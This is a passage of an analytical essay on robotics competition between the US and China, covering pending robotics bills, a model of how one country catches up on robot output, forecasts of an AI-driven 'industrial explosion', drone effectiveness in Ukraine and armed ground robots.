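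The United States still has no national robotics strategy. Two bills would create a commission to recommend one. House members introduced the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) in February, and four senators introduced a Senate version in June. Both went to committee. Jeff Burnstein of the trade group A3 told The Robot Report that the commission "could be the first major step" towards a strategy.

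It would be a slow step. The commission would have two years to write its final report, according to the Office of Rep. McClellan (2026), who is one of the House sponsors, so even a commission created in January 2027 would not have to finish before 2029. The bill would lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

Jay Obernolte, who chaired a House hearing on robots in April, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte at Robots Made in America* that the country needed a strategy to support manufacturing and workers. He also sponsors a bill against robot imports, described in Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). Another bill, described in DLA Piper's *Congressional Robotics Caucus* (2025), would stop federal agencies from buying or operating foreign-made robots. In July the House voted to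 ban the military from using Chinese robots, according to Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. Such bans reserve customers for American robot makers but don't fund factories for parts such as gears.

The October proclamation on robot imports allows for something closer to industrial policy. Stan reports that if trade talks fail, the president could choose a programme to encourage new investment in American production.

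Most of the federal money so far is military. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) puts the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems at $13.4 billion for fiscal year 2026 and $53.6 billion for 2027. It notes that the Pentagon pays for early research and specialised military machines, but not for expanding commercial production. American suppliers may still learn to make better motors by supplying a factory that makes 5,000 military robots. But that factory will do less to lower the price of a warehouse humanoid if the military version needs different parts.

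### Catching up from a tenth of the output

Suppose country A makes a tenth as many robots as country B. Thanks to better software, A doubles its yearly output every six months, while B doubles every year. After t years the two are level when

0.1 × 2^(2t) = 2^t

which gives t = log₂ 10, or about 3.3 years. By then A makes 100 times as many robots as at the start and B makes ten times as many. A still has fewer robots at work, because B made more in the earlier years. Counting only robots built since the start, A catches up after 4.2 years.

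This assumes that A can start growing immediately. If A first spends two years building parts plants while B keeps doubling, it takes 7.3 years in total to catch up. Each year of delay adds two years to the total, one for the wait and one to make up for B's growth during it.

It also assumes that B never learns A's method. If B copied it and then also doubled every six months, the ratio between them would stop changing.

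| B copies A's method after | A's output as a share of B's from then on |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 12% |
| 6 months | 14% |
| 1 year | 20% |
| 2 years | 40% |

With a lag like the one Raschka measured, A would gain almost nothing. A can catch up only if its advantage is something B can't copy within three years, such as a large stock of the chips that robots need while they work, or skilled suppliers. B may also fail to use what it copies. For example, a country with weak demand for robots won't double its output every six months just because its software has improved.

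The real starting gap in humanoids is wider than ten to one. If Chinese companies make 95% of them, as one reading of IDC's data suggests, everyone else together would need more than four years to catch up at these rates. But total output is still so small that a single American plant making 50,000 humanoids a year could change the ratio. Changing it would be much harder for industrial robots, motors and gears, where China's output is already large.

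### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that very capable AI could make it possible for a manufacturing industry to grow at rates that sound implausible, such as doubling every six months. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and call the essay a "rough research note".

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. It might plan the day's production, design a better layout for the plant and tell a novice through a headset how to repair a machine. They guess that this would double each worker's output, that better-run organisations would triple the total, and that moving more people into manual work would double it again. Together these would raise output 12-fold, which they round to ten.

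In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots, along with the factories and machines they need. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such an economy could at first copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology. Growth would then speed up as designs improved. In a third stage, nanotechnology would build things from individual molecules. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for physical output eventually doubling every week in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

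Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to come later and move more slowly than progress in AI itself. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. A company that has trained a good AI system can run millions of copies straight away, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them.

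*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time by another method. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast industries could reproduce their own equipment if labour were free. For example, a hypothetical factory with $100 million of equipment might make $150 million of machinery a year and use up $50 million of materials, energy and worn parts. That leaves $100 million a year, enough to duplicate its equipment. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder gets roughly annual doubling even with cautious assumptions and heavy regulation, and doesn't think scarce raw materials are a hard limit.

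The argument depends first on AI that can do almost all human thinking and robots that can do almost all manual work. In February 2026, robots could do only small parts of assembling IKEA furniture. Aschenbrenner answers that AI researchers will solve robotics. This is possible, but it makes the argument depend on a second forecast.

Construction time matters too. If each factory makes enough machinery for g copies a year and each copy takes d years to build, output grows at a rate r that satisfies

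r = g × e^(−rd)

If each factory makes enough machinery for one copy of itself a year and construction takes six months, output doubles about once a year. If construction takes two years, output doubles every 1.6 years. For output to double every six months with two-year construction, each factory would have to make enough machinery for 22 copies a year. So AI that designed better robots but did not shorten construction could not produce the growth in the example above. Plants would also have to be built and approved faster.

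Industry averages can also hide a bottleneck. An input-output table may show that a country makes plenty of machinery, though it makes none of the grinders needed for small robot gears. AI could design around the missing machine or help build it, but that takes time and would delay the whole loop. An economy would also have to put most of its output into new factories instead of things people want to use. Binder thinks competition between countries would make restraint unstable. That is plausible for two rivals who fear each other, but voters might still object to a steelworks being built near their homes.

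Even if the argument is right, it doesn't clearly favour the country with the best AI, because the first stage multiplies the factories and workers a country already has. China accounts for about 28% of world manufacturing output and the United States for 17%. If only the United States got the tenfold increase, it would make six times as much as China, but if both countries got it, China would still make about 1.6 times as much as the United States. The increase would surely take longer than a few months, so Chinese factories would probably have similar AI before American factories had completed it.

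Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. Such a state can move workers and clear land quickly. It can also order the wrong factories to be built, and China's humanoid robot makers may already be able to make more robots than they can sell. The software leader would have its best chance of winning the industrial race if its AI lead grew sharply just before robots could build robots, and if it used that time to build plants at home or with allies.

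### What drones in Ukraine show

Russia's war in Ukraine has tested how quantity trades off against software quality in cheap drones. Ukrainian officials say the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. The US Army was buying around 50,000 a year in late 2025, according to its secretary. Ukraine started with very little drone industry and expanded it in about two years, much faster than anyone has built up magnet production. It did so mostly by assembling imported parts, many of them Chinese.

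Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, wrote in February 2025 that drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. But they estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the pilot's skill. Russian jamming often cut the radio link between drone and pilot.

Software can add to military strength by making each weapon more effective. Kateryna Bondar of the American think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that letting a drone steer itself over the last stretch to its target could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, 10,000 drones would score 7,500 hits instead of 1,500. Without the software, it would take 50,000 drones, five times as many, to score 7,500 hits.

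The more the guidance computer costs, the less of that gain remains. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine from the company Auterion for about $50 million, or about $1,500 each.

| Drone | Cost | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | $500 | 15% | $3,300 |
| With a $1,500 kit | $2,000 | 75% | $2,700 |
| With a $100 kit | $600 | 75% | $800 |

The more expensive kit barely pays for itself on a $500 drone, though it saves pilots' time and makes more sense on a larger aircraft. The cheap kit cuts the cost of a hit by three-quarters. Good software was therefore most valuable to an army that could put it on cheap hardware in large numbers.

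The gains from better software are also limited. An army that already hits with 75% of its drones can get at most a third more hits from better guidance, but it can keep adding drones. Both armies also found a way around jamming that needed no AI, flying drones that trail a thin glass fibre, which carries the pilot's signals and can't be jammed by radio. Russia was the first to use them widely.

American drones did poorly in the early years of the war in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that Ukrainian soldiers found many of them expensive, fragile and easy to jam. Their makers had good engineers, but they had designed for a different kind of war and could not change their products as quickly as workshops near the front. This is some of the best evidence that companies learn from robots in use. It may apply less well to ground robots, which have to cross mud and rubble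 and which armies usually want to recover, because drones fly over obstacles and are rarely used more than once.

### Armed robots on the ground

There is much less evidence for armed ground robots, and a good deal of it is publicity. Chinese state television has shown a humanoid in a helmet crawling under barbed wire and placing a mock explosive charge beside four-legged "robot wolves". ChinaTechNews' *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026) identifies the maker as Norinco, a state-backed weapons company, and says the broadcast didn't give the number built. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that developers have built prototypes for engineering, chemical defence and reconnaissance, but that outsiders don't know whether any combat unit has one. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal (2026), the humanoid copies an operator's movements and is not fully autonomous.

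The film appeared days before an air show where Norinco wants to impress customers. CGTN's *China's 'robotic wolves' rehearse ahead of Airshow China* (2026) also describes robotic wolves that can work in formation and enter dangerous places instead of soldiers, but it covers a rehearsal for the same show.

Army exercises are better evidence. *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (China Military Online, 2026) shows troops training with robot dogs and small drones, but it gives little evidence of how well the machines would perform in combat. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of a Unitree robot with wheels on its legs appeared in joint drills in Mongolia. The commercial model runs on an Nvidia computer. In 2022, Unitree, Boston Dynamics and others publicly pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose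 robots. The drills show how easily a civilian lead in robotics can become a military one, though they don't show that Unitree broke its pledge, because a buyer can add a gun without the maker's help.

Ukraine offers the clearest record of ground robots in combat. In December 2024 its Khartiia Brigade reported an attack near Kharkiv carried out only with drones and ground robots, some of them armed. In July 2025 another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. These are the brigades' own accounts. Ukrainian units use most of their ground robots to carry supplies and wounded soldiers, and operators generally steer the robots by remote control. Robohub also mentions humanoids in Ukraine but gives no numbers or results.

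ChinaTechNews reports that in November the president of El Salvador shared a video of a robot dog firing into a doorway during army raids in Haiti. The video is evidence that an army has used an armed robot dog outside training, but it doesn't show whether the robot chose its own targets.

American planners expect more robot warfare. In June a Senate committee proposed a robot-warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). DefenseScoop reported in December that the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone work, and wanted it operating by October 2027.

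When a human operator controls a ground robot, an army can make do with mediocre software, and it gains more from a second cheap robot than from a better language model. Better software would matter more if jamming cut off the operators, or if one soldier had to direct dozens of robots at once. The robots would then have to navigate on their own and recover from their own mistakes. Frontier models have begun to do this well in simulation, but still too slowly for a robot under fire.
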